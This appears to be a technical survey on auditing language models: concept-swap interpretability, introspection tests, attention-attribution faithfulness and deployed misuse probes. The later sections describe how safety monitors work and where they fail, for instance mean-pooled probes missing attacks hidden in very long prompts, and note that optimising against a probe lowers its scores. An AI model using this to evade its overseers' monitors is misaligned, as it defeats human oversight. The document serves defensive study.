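Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from causal effects instead of labelled examples. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

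J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

The matrix J describes how small changes to each number at layer ℓ change each number in the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's output step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and each word has its own direction in layer ℓ.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each word's direction, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would then have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The table shows some of the results on Claude models.

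| Task | Swap | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | spider to ant | "8" became "6" |
| Think of a sport, then name it | soccer to rugby | "Soccer" became "Rugby" |
| Finish a rhyming couplet | fight to light | "coming fight" became "morning light" |
| Name an author who wrote in the language of a passage | Spanish to French | García Márquez became Victor Hugo |
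| Continue the same passage | Spanish to French | The text stayed in Spanish |

The first example is informative because "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Countries were the easiest concepts to swap, and number words were much harder. Swapping France for China could change the answers about capital, language and continent together.

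The Spanish passages are the closest parallel to a concept flag. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the text, or checking for a sentence in another language. The swap changed the answers in the first two tasks but had little effect in the other two. A per-token record would show the same flag in all four tasks, although only two depended on the concept. The experiment used only eight passages, but the difference in the swap's effect was large.

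The researchers also built ordinary difference-of-means probes for the unstated concepts and split each probe's direction in two. One part combined up to 25 lens directions and accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping only this part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the lens part at its original values, the success rate fell to 6%. Most of what a probe detects may therefore contribute little to the answer.

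An interpretability researcher wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request. The reviewer found the main claim convincing and partially replicated the results on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual tests worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker. On questions that require an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unstated intermediate concept, so this test didn't confirm that Qwen used the intermediate step. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

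### What probes detect and models don't report

A reviewer could also ask the assistant whether anything had seemed wrong when it wrote "60". In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether models can answer the simpler question of whether someone had altered their activations. Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 while a model processed ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the model if its computation had changed. Sham runs included the same question but no alteration, so a model that always answered "yes" would be wrong on those runs.

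| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the altered layer | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.958 accuracy |
| Linear probe at the altered layer | Mistral-7B | 0.750 accuracy |
| The models' own reports | Both, pooled | AUC of about 0.5007 |
| Confidence attached to the report | Qwen2.5-7B | AUC of 0.647 |
| Reports after training on this task | Qwen2.5-7B | AUC of about 1.0 |

The probes were right on 46 and 36 of 48 test activations. Ferrara trained 200 probes per model on shuffled labels, and none did as well. At deeper layers, the probes made no errors on the test set, so the information was still present shortly before the models answered. Yet over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs, the models' reports were almost exactly at chance. Six other models did no better, though they were tested on far fewer pairs.

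The trained model correctly classified 100 altered runs and 100 sham runs, so the test could detect a model able to report the change. Without that training, Qwen2.5-7B almost always answered that nothing had changed, but with less confidence when something had. Some information about the change therefore reached its output, even though its yes-or-no answer rarely reflected it.

Anthropic's experiments had a more positive result. When the researchers planted a word's lens direction in Claude and asked about it, Claude named the word in most trials. Claude may be better at this than the smaller open models, or a planted word may be easier to report than an alteration that corresponds to no particular word. If the assistant denied having represented anything as wrong while giving the refund answer, its denial would be poor evidence. But 0.958 isn't an estimate of how well a probe would detect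 naturally occurring doubt, because Ferrara created the difference that the probes detected.

### Testing one flagged token

To test whether the factuality signal affected "60", a reviewer has to change the vector at "within", which the model used to compute the probabilities for "60". If the probe's score of 0.81 came from the vector at "60", the model computed that vector after choosing the token. The signal in that vector can't have caused "60", though it could have influenced the words that followed.

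The reviewer would run the same model version on the stored text up to "within" and confirm that "60" again has a probability of 0.46. At layer 18, they would then replace the activation's component along the probe's direction with its typical value in similar, unflagged answers, and let the remaining layers run. Using several values from the normal range would avoid the extreme changes common in steering experiments. Changing the activation by the same amount along random directions would show how much the probability moves for unrelated reasons.

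Suppose the random changes move the probability of "60" by no more than 0.03. If removing the concern signal raises the probability from 0.46 to 0.60, the signal had been making "60" less likely, which would be evidence that the model wrote the figure despite representing it as doubtful. If the probability falls to 0.30, whatever the probe detects had been making "60" more likely, and "factuality concern" is probably the wrong name for it. If the probability hardly changes, the reviewer has no evidence that the signal affected it, but would need to repeat the test over several layers, and with a newly trained probe, before concluding that the model did not use the signal.

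A second test would change the policy from 30 days to 60. The probe's score should fall and the probability of "60" should rise. The reviewer could then copy only the original run's concern component into the new run. If the probability of "60" dropped back towards 0.46, and copying random components didn't have the same effect, the signal would probably be part of how the policy influenced this token.

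## Experiments on whether attended tokens caused the output

The refund entry gives the "30" in the shop's policy an attention weight of 0.11, but this doesn't show that this "30" affected the answer. As with concept flags, testing for an effect requires an intervention. The first such tests, on small text classifiers in 2019, started a long dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does.

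### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of the models, a BiLSTM encoder processed the text in both directions, and a single attention layer took a weighted average of the resulting vectors to make the prediction. If the attention weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

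The first test compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each word would change the prediction, and with the effect of leaving each word out. The table shows the average agreement on four datasets, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Ranges cover the two classes in a dataset.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: gradients | BiLSTM: leaving words out | Simple encoder: gradients |
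|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder processed each word separately, so the vector at each word represented only that word. Its agreement was much better, which suggests that mixing words before the attention layer caused part of the problem.

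The second test shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different ones that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01. An alternative set of weights that emphasised "was" gave the same score. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard, testing only whether an attention weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, regardless of which words contributed to that vector. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the final classifier. For example, removing the first of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 leaves 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling.

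In the main type of model tested, removing only the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted class in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with roughly 2% to 5% when a random sentence was removed. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the class. The top weight was therefore more informative than a random choice, but usually no single sentence determined the prediction.

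Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one after another until the predicted class changed. Removing them in order of attention often changed the class sooner than removing them in random order. But for 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking the vectors by gradient took fewer removals than ranking them by attention on more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

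The main reply came from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights while holding everything else in the trained model fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

- Compare the learned weights with uniform ones.
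- Measure how much the weights vary when the same model is trained from different random starting points.
- Use frozen weights from trained models as a diagnostic.
- Train a whole model to produce misleading attention.

Even when alternative attention distributions could be found reliably, they did badly on the diagnostic. The learned weights therefore seem to contain something the alternatives lacked.

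Part of the disagreement is about two qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, defines an explanation as plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. A summary that lists the policy's "30" is plausible because a person would look there too, but it is faithful only if the "30" affected the answer. A comma could also have strongly influenced the answer, even though that explanation would seem implausible.

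The review also reports that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures in Serrano and Smith's experiments. This overstates the single-removal results. When removing a random sentence affected the output more than removing the top-weighted one, the difference in effect was usually tiny and the two attention weights were close.

Bastings and Filippova raised a more practical objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020). They asked why researchers should use attention to rank input tokens by importance when other methods, such as gradient-based ones, were designed for that purpose.

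These experiments do not settle whether attended tokens cause a text generator's output. The classifiers had only one or two attention layers, and the last one fed almost directly into the decision. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, with MLP blocks in between, so an average over its heads could be misleading even if some of them were very informative. A film review also usually contains several signs of the reviewer's opinion, so removing one sentence often leaves the predicted class unchanged. But a generated token such as "60" may depend on a single number in the prompt, and its probability can change a lot before another token becomes more likely.

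### How a deletion test works

Tests on text generators mostly use a simple definition of influence: a token influenced the output if removing it changes the output's probability. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, measure this with the top-k drop:

drop = ln p(output | full text) − ln p(output | text without the k top-ranked tokens)

Suppose removing the five tokens listed in the refund entry lowers the probability of "60" from 0.46 to 0.10. The log probability then drops by ln(0.46/0.10), or about 1.53. If removing five random tokens lowers the probability only to 0.40, the drop is about 0.14. Removing almost any five tokens could have some effect, so the evidence for the list is the difference between the two drops.

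A second measure tests the tokens' numerical scores as well as which tokens rank highest. The experimenter removes many random sets of tokens, each time adding up the scores of the remaining tokens and measuring the probability of the output, then checks whether higher totals go with higher probabilities.

In the refund answer, the policy's "30" is evidence against "60", so if the model used it, deleting it should make "60" more likely. The top-k drop would then be negative for the most relevant token in the prompt. A reviewer should therefore test the listed tokens one at a time and look for a change in either direction. A small change wouldn't prove that a token was irrelevant. If the policy stated the limit twice, for example, the model might still be able to use one copy after the other was deleted.

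### Unnatural text and unequal deletions

If the number were removed, the shop's policy would allow returns "within days of delivery". The output might then change because this wording is odd, even if the original output did not depend on the number.

Zhao and Shan tried to reduce this problem with a softer test. It keeps each token's input vector with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets the vector to zero, rather than always deleting the top-ranked tokens. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that the test made comparisons unfair, because methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention scores kept 17.

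They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 keep 40% of tokens on average. Squaring them to get 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 lowers that share to 22% without changing the ranking.

Huang and Chan repeated the test with target shares from 5% to 95% on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two measures, and higher is better on both. The first is higher when the top-scoring tokens are enough to keep the output close to the original, and the second is higher when removing those tokens changes the output. Each range covers the two models' averages over five datasets.

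| Method | Keeping top tokens | Removing top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.50 to 0.78 |
| Raw attention in the last layer | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.88 |
| Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients and attention | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.52 to 0.92 |

Raw attention was better than random at finding tokens worth keeping. On the removal measure, it was slightly better than random on one model and slightly worse on the other. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the best average for removal on both models but not for keeping. Even the better methods generally beat random scores only when the target share was above about half.

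The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed vectors may still differ from anything the model would normally process. A reviewer of the refund answer could avoid much of this problem by changing the policy's "30" to "45" instead of deleting it.

The test also has two versions, which measure different things. In one, the model recomputes its attention after the change and can get the same information from other tokens. In the other, the experimenter freezes the attention weights from the original run, so the result mainly reflects the content those weights carried. The frozen version is closer to what an audit record describes.

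### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues begin by observing that attention heads do different jobs. They gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the three field goals. Two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. When the researchers averaged the attention scores across all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

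Their method, AT2, gives each head h a coefficient θ and scores a token s as

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the head's attention weight on s, averaged over the output tokens. In the earlier four-head example, three heads give "not" a weight of 0.03 and the first token 0.85, and the fourth gives them 0.80 and 0.10. With coefficients of 0.1 for the first three heads and 0.9 for the fourth, "not" scores about 0.73 and the first token about 0.35. The plain average had ranked the first token far ahead. These scores are predictions of influence rather than shares of attention, so they don't have to add up to 1.

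To find the coefficients, the researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples, each hiding about half of the tokens from every head. They then fitted the coefficients to predict how the output's probability changed. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), but it only has to be done once per model.

The AT2 experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini for summaries and questions about supplied texts, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with its own written reasoning as the source. AT2 consistently beat both the plain average of attention and a gradient method, and did about as well as methods that make many deletions for every new answer. The plain average was much less reliable and did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. An earlier study by Cohen-Wang and others had also found that averages worked well for some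 models and badly for others.

Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so an operator might not need a special dataset for each use. The models also answered questions more accurately when the researchers used the scores to remove less important passages from long prompts.

These results are the best evidence that attention can predict what influences an output, but they have limits for a per-token record. AT2 learns from the effects of deletions and the tests measure the same effects, so any faults in the deletion method may affect both. The researchers trained AT2 to explain whole sentences, averaging attention over every token in the sentence, so a score for "60" alone could be noisier. They also used models with ordinary attention weights, which the linear-attention layers in some newer models lack.

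### A stress test with long prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution methods on prompts where the relevant text is known in advance. They hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant passage and asked the model about it. For example, one sentence gave "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, and they asked for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured how much of each method's total score fell on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question, and counted the rest as misattributed.

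Three of the methods depend on attention: attention rollout, AtMan (which changes attention weights and measures the effect) and AT2. The others use gradients, changes in the predicted tokens, or a method from game theory for dividing credit. Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain average of attention weights, so the results do not apply to it directly.

On Llama-2-7B, the share of the score that went to relevant text fell steeply once prompts exceeded about 1,000 tokens. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods were close to a baseline that scores every token equally. The paper reports that misattribution exceeded 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the score went to irrelevant text.

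Even with 90% of the score on irrelevant tokens, a list of the five highest-scoring positions could be correct. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are relevant and together get 8% of the score, the average relevant token still scores nearly nine times as much as the average irrelevant one. But in an example with AT2 at 1,000 tokens, much of the misplaced score fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of", which could push relevant tokens off the list.

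The measure can also overrate a method that gives most of its score to the opening tokens. The whole system prompt counts as relevant, so such a method would do well even if it hadn't found the password.

An operator could run this test on the audited model, using prompts as long as those the model receives in real use. For the refund assistant, the hidden sentence could be a return limit placed among unrelated shop policies.

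### Changing the attention itself

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attention affects the answer. They put three contradictory passwords in the prompt, and the model favoured the first. They then added increasingly large constants to the attention scores of the second message before the softmax. The probability of the second password rose from about 14% to about 40%, the probability of the first fell, and the model's answer switched.

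Dangal and Shakya made a similar change and got a very different result. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small models. At the strongest setting, the average attention weight on such tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. These percentages are relative to a small starting weight, which rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

| Model | Effect on the use of context |
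|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 points worse at long ones |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes the computation rather than controlling it. Their evidence is limited because they confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

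Dangal and Shakya also compared how well two models picked out a name from among three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention fell faster with distance in the LLaMA model, so its lower success rate is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya count the result as evidence against the importance of attention. Better evidence for their view is that both models did better at longer distances, where their attention was weaker. But the design also changed the spacing between the facts, which could explain some of this improvement.

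The results of the two interventions are compatible if the effect of extra attention depends on what the attended vector contains. Extra attention to a rival password brings in a rival answer, but the vector for "of" may contain little that the model can use. Another of Dangal and Shakya's experiments fits this explanation. Raising attention to existing commas and other function words had brought no clear overall benefit, but inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries helped GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B more than inserting random words did. A new comma gives the model another vector in which to collect information.

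### Replacing the output of selected heads

Attention weights are only one part of what a head does, so a more direct test replaces the head's whole output. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, run a model on two similar prompts that require different answers. While the model processes the first prompt, they replace the outputs of a few heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the second prompt. If the model then prefers the second prompt's answer, those outputs were enough to convey the difference between the prompts. For the refund assistant, the two prompts could be identical except for a return limit of 30 or 60 days.

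He and colleagues audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: working out which of two people received something, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each audit they registered a claim, such as that two heads are enough to switch the answer in more than 90% of cases. They then ran new pairs of prompts until the evidence was strong enough to keep the risk of a false claim below 5%.

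Of 223 claims, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. A few attention heads were often enough. In one family of models, recalling capitals required two heads at 1.5 billion parameters but three at both 0.5 billion and 3 billion, though all three models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly.

A list of important heads may not carry over to a retrained model. He et al. examined ten copies of Pythia-160m, a small language model, whose training differed only in the random seed. On the task with two people, all ten were 91% to 99% accurate. One head was enough in two copies, two heads were enough in four copies, and three heads were enough in three copies. The smallest set found in the last copy had five heads. The best single head could switch the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one copy but on only 23.6% in another.

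The heads also changed during training. In one copy, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% for most of training, while the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. An operator who chose heads for an attention summary would therefore need to retest them after each update, even if the assistant's accuracy hadn't changed.

Tests with few prompts can be misleading. When He and colleagues estimated success rates in GPT-2 models from 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. These were borderline claims, and an operator who only needs heads that work well could accept less precision.

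Replacing a head's output shows that the head can carry the answer, but not which earlier token the information came from. For an audit record, this experiment would identify which heads to include, and their attention weights would then suggest the source tokens. Nobody has yet shown that a list of tokens made this way predicts the effect of deleting tokens better than AT2 does.

### Gradients and attribution graphs

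Gradient methods take account of the MLP blocks and value vectors, which attention weights leave out. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, compute

influence(t) = ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ = ∂y/∂xₜ

Here xₜ is the input vector of token t, y is the model's final vector, and v selects what to explain. One choice of v explains the score of one token, such as "60". Another, called Fisher Scope, explains the change in all the next-token probabilities together. A single backward pass, which computes gradients by running through the model in reverse, gives the influence of every input token.

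Liu and colleagues removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked as most influential, then combined the resulting falls in the correct token's log-probability into one score. Across six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, Fisher Scope scored 0.80 to 1.81, compared with 0.18 to 0.42 for random removal. Older gradient methods usually scored slightly lower than Fisher Scope. The comparison did not include attention weights.

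Other tests comparing gradients with attention have had mixed results. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, AT2 beat a simple gradient method. Huang and Chan found no consistent winner between gradients and raw attention, and gradient methods also did badly on Zhang and colleagues' long prompts. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes to the input, and deleting a word is a large change. They can also overstate the importance of early tokens, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks.

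Timings differ between studies. Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for a backward pass and 0.069 seconds for a forward pass in one short example on a small model, with gradients for the model's weights switched off. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found AT2 more than eight times as fast as a backward pass and more than twice as fast as a forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B, even when it had to recompute the attention weights. Using learned weights is probably faster for routine use, though how much faster depends on the software and the length of the text.

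Both kinds of method can miss influence that passes through the answer. If a model works out an intermediate result and then copies it, the final token may depend mainly on the model's own earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces such influence back to the prompt. Its method, CAGE, takes the scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the rest so that the scores of each generated token's sources add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the output.

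Suppose a final figure gets 0.2 of its score from the first sentence of a prompt and 0.8 from an intermediate result in the answer. The intermediate result gets 0.1 of its score from the first sentence and 0.9 from the second. The first sentence's total share of the final figure's score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the second sentence's is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method that counted only direct influence would assign the second sentence a share of 0.

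On three datasets that require several steps, CAGE improved every deletion result in Walker and Ewetz's main comparison. The average improvement was 11% on two of the datasets and 16% on mathematical questions. The 40% gain that Walker and Ewetz highlight is on a separate measure of how evenly the scores cover the relevant sentences.

The choice of starting scores often mattered more than the graph. On long questions with Llama 3 8B, the graph improved the result for a combination of attention and gradients from 0.470 to 0.418 (lower is better). Deleting one sentence at a time gave 0.341 without the graph and 0.307 with it. The graph takes little computation, but it requires scores for every generated step, not only the final answer.

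A per-token audit record contains part of such a graph, because each entry can list earlier words of the answer as well as words in the prompt. In the refund entry, "within" and "refund" account for 0.11 of the attention. A reviewer could look up the entries for those two words and follow their sources back to the prompt, but much of each path would be missing because each entry lists only five positions.

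### Which attention summary has the best support

The evidence so far is strongest for learned head weights. They predict the effect of deletions on models where the plain average fails, and they take little compute to use once trained. The table compares them with the alternatives.

| Summary | Evidence that it identifies influential tokens | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of raw weights | Good on some models, poor on others | Collecting the weights |
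| Selected heads | Replacing a few heads can switch the answer on narrow tasks, but the source tokens remain untested | A search for each model and task |
| Learned head weights | As good as many deletions per answer on three models, but unreliable on long prompts | About 64,000 forward passes once, then less than half a pass per answer |
| Gradients | Much better than random removal, with mixed results against attention | One backward pass per explained token |
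| Attribution graph | Improves other methods on answers with several steps | Scores for every generated step |

An operator who adopts learned weights should record the version of the coefficients and refit them whenever the model changes. The raw weight is worth storing next to each learned score, because it records how much the heads attended to the token in that run, while the learned score predicts the effect of deleting the token. For the refund answer, the reviewer could test that prediction on the policy's "30" by changing the number and rerunning the model.

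## Cost, accuracy and verification in live systems

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers could stop, alter and rerun. An operator recording live traffic has to capture each signal while the model serves many users, and may later have to convince an outsider that the stored values are genuine. The best evidence on live probes comes from systems that detect misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of research papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe screens traffic before a check that takes more compute.

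### Why Google's probes missed attacks in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used the results when it deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because adding them made training 22 times as expensive. But people send Gemini very long prompts, such as entire code repositories. The researchers' harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the harmful ones similarly, with an attack request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

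| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention-weighted probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention-weighted probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
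| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

A harmful request of 100 tokens has almost no influence on a mean over 900,000 tokens. An attention-weighted average can fail in the same way. If it gives each suspicious token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 suspicious tokens still get only about 10% of the total weight.

Taking the highest moving average finds the request, but it also picks out the most suspicious passage in every harmless repository. The probe the team selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, then takes the highest result. It did nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which takes more computation to train.

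The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a low error doesn't mean a probe catches nearly every attack. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks whose purpose became clear only over several messages, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of their probe outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main table its error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

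### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Running the probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models. An operator can therefore run a probe on every prompt and call a language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. This arrangement is called a cascade. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system would accept prompts that score below 0.2, flag those above 0.9 and send the rest to the language model.

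Combining the probe with calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Calling Flash much more often raised the error again, so the probe improved accuracy as well as saving money.

An audit record for a cascade has to include the probe's score, both thresholds and any verdict from the language model. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether the probe dismissed an unflagged prompt or the language model cleared it.

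Anthropic developed a similar system, described by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. The probes also worked well as the first stage of a cascade. Retraining only the model's final layer produced a stronger detector that outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also uses a linear probe and smooths its token scores with a moving average.

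People who optimise against a probe can lower its scores, so a low score is weaker evidence when someone had a reason to avoid detection.

### Locating harm within a conversation

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe the Iris Cyber Probe, which is designed to find the harmful part of a long conversation. A verdict on a whole prompt doesn't identify the words that caused it. Their company, Reflection AI, built the probe for its own model, Beam-501B-A23B. At each token, the probe compresses one layer's vector from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, so the score depends on the earlier conversation as well as the current token.

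Alfano and colleagues compare the main published designs:

| Developer | Processing of each token | Combining tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Linear | Moving average | A turn |
| Google DeepMind | Small neural network | Attention within windows, then the maximum | The whole conversation |
| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay | A turn |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Memory updated at every token | A chunk |

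Alfano and colleagues tested whether it helps to train probes with a label for each chunk of a conversation, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation. They trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with chunk labels and one with a single label for each conversation, and scored both with a version of AUC limited to false-alarm rates below 10%. In one pair, chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900, but slightly lowered the score for recognising harmful conversations, from 0.958 to 0.947. If an operator prints the score of a probe trained on whole conversations beside every token, the scores may therefore identify harmful conversations well but be unreliable for locating the harmful requests within them.

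The main test used 6,282 conversations, most of them long sessions in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools. Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with several language models that read the text, including Kimi K3. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set, then kept the thresholds fixed.

| Share flagged | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 reading the text |
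|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful single requests, from another dataset | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests, from another dataset | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's advantage is mostly in locating harm, since the two detectors found nearly the same share of harmful conversations. But the probe raised more false alarms on single requests and coding sessions. The coding comparison isn't exact because Kimi K3 scored whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

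Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks came from conversations that contained harm. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those conversations, but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. The probe's memory may keep the score high after a harmful request. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because many of these chunks looked harmful when Alfano and colleagues read them.

A language model produced all the labels by working through a set of policy questions for each chunk. The probe was trained on about a million of that model's judgements, while Kimi K3 got a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The test excluded chunks without a clear label. The 93.1% is therefore how often the probe agreed with another model's judgements of harm in the clearer cases, and agreement with human labels could be lower.

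The first alert came before the first harmful chunk in 10% of 2,828 harmful conversations, during it in 56% and after it in 28%. The remaining 6% had no alert. A reviewer who assumed that the harm started at the first alert would often be wrong.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. The estimated share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone trying to avoid it.

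### Capturing activations from a serving engine

Serving engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, process many users' requests together. At each step, the engine stacks vectors from different requests into one table, whose rows change as requests start and finish. The engine may also split a long prompt over several steps.

Suppose one step has customer A's token at position 268 in row 0 and customer B's prompt tokens at positions 40 to 42 in rows 1 to 3. If A's answer then ends, B's next token may be in row 0. Software that kept assigning row 0 to A would store B's score in A's record. Khatri's library, Undercurrent, avoids this by recomputing each row's request and position from the engine's schedule at every step.

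The software can also capture the wrong vector. In vLLM, each layer of a Llama-type model returns the MLP output and the residual stream separately, before adding them. A program that saved only the first vector would mislabel the MLP output as the residual stream. Undercurrent adds the two vectors. To check this, Khatri ran two tiny models in both vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another library for running models, and required the captured vectors to match within 0.1%.

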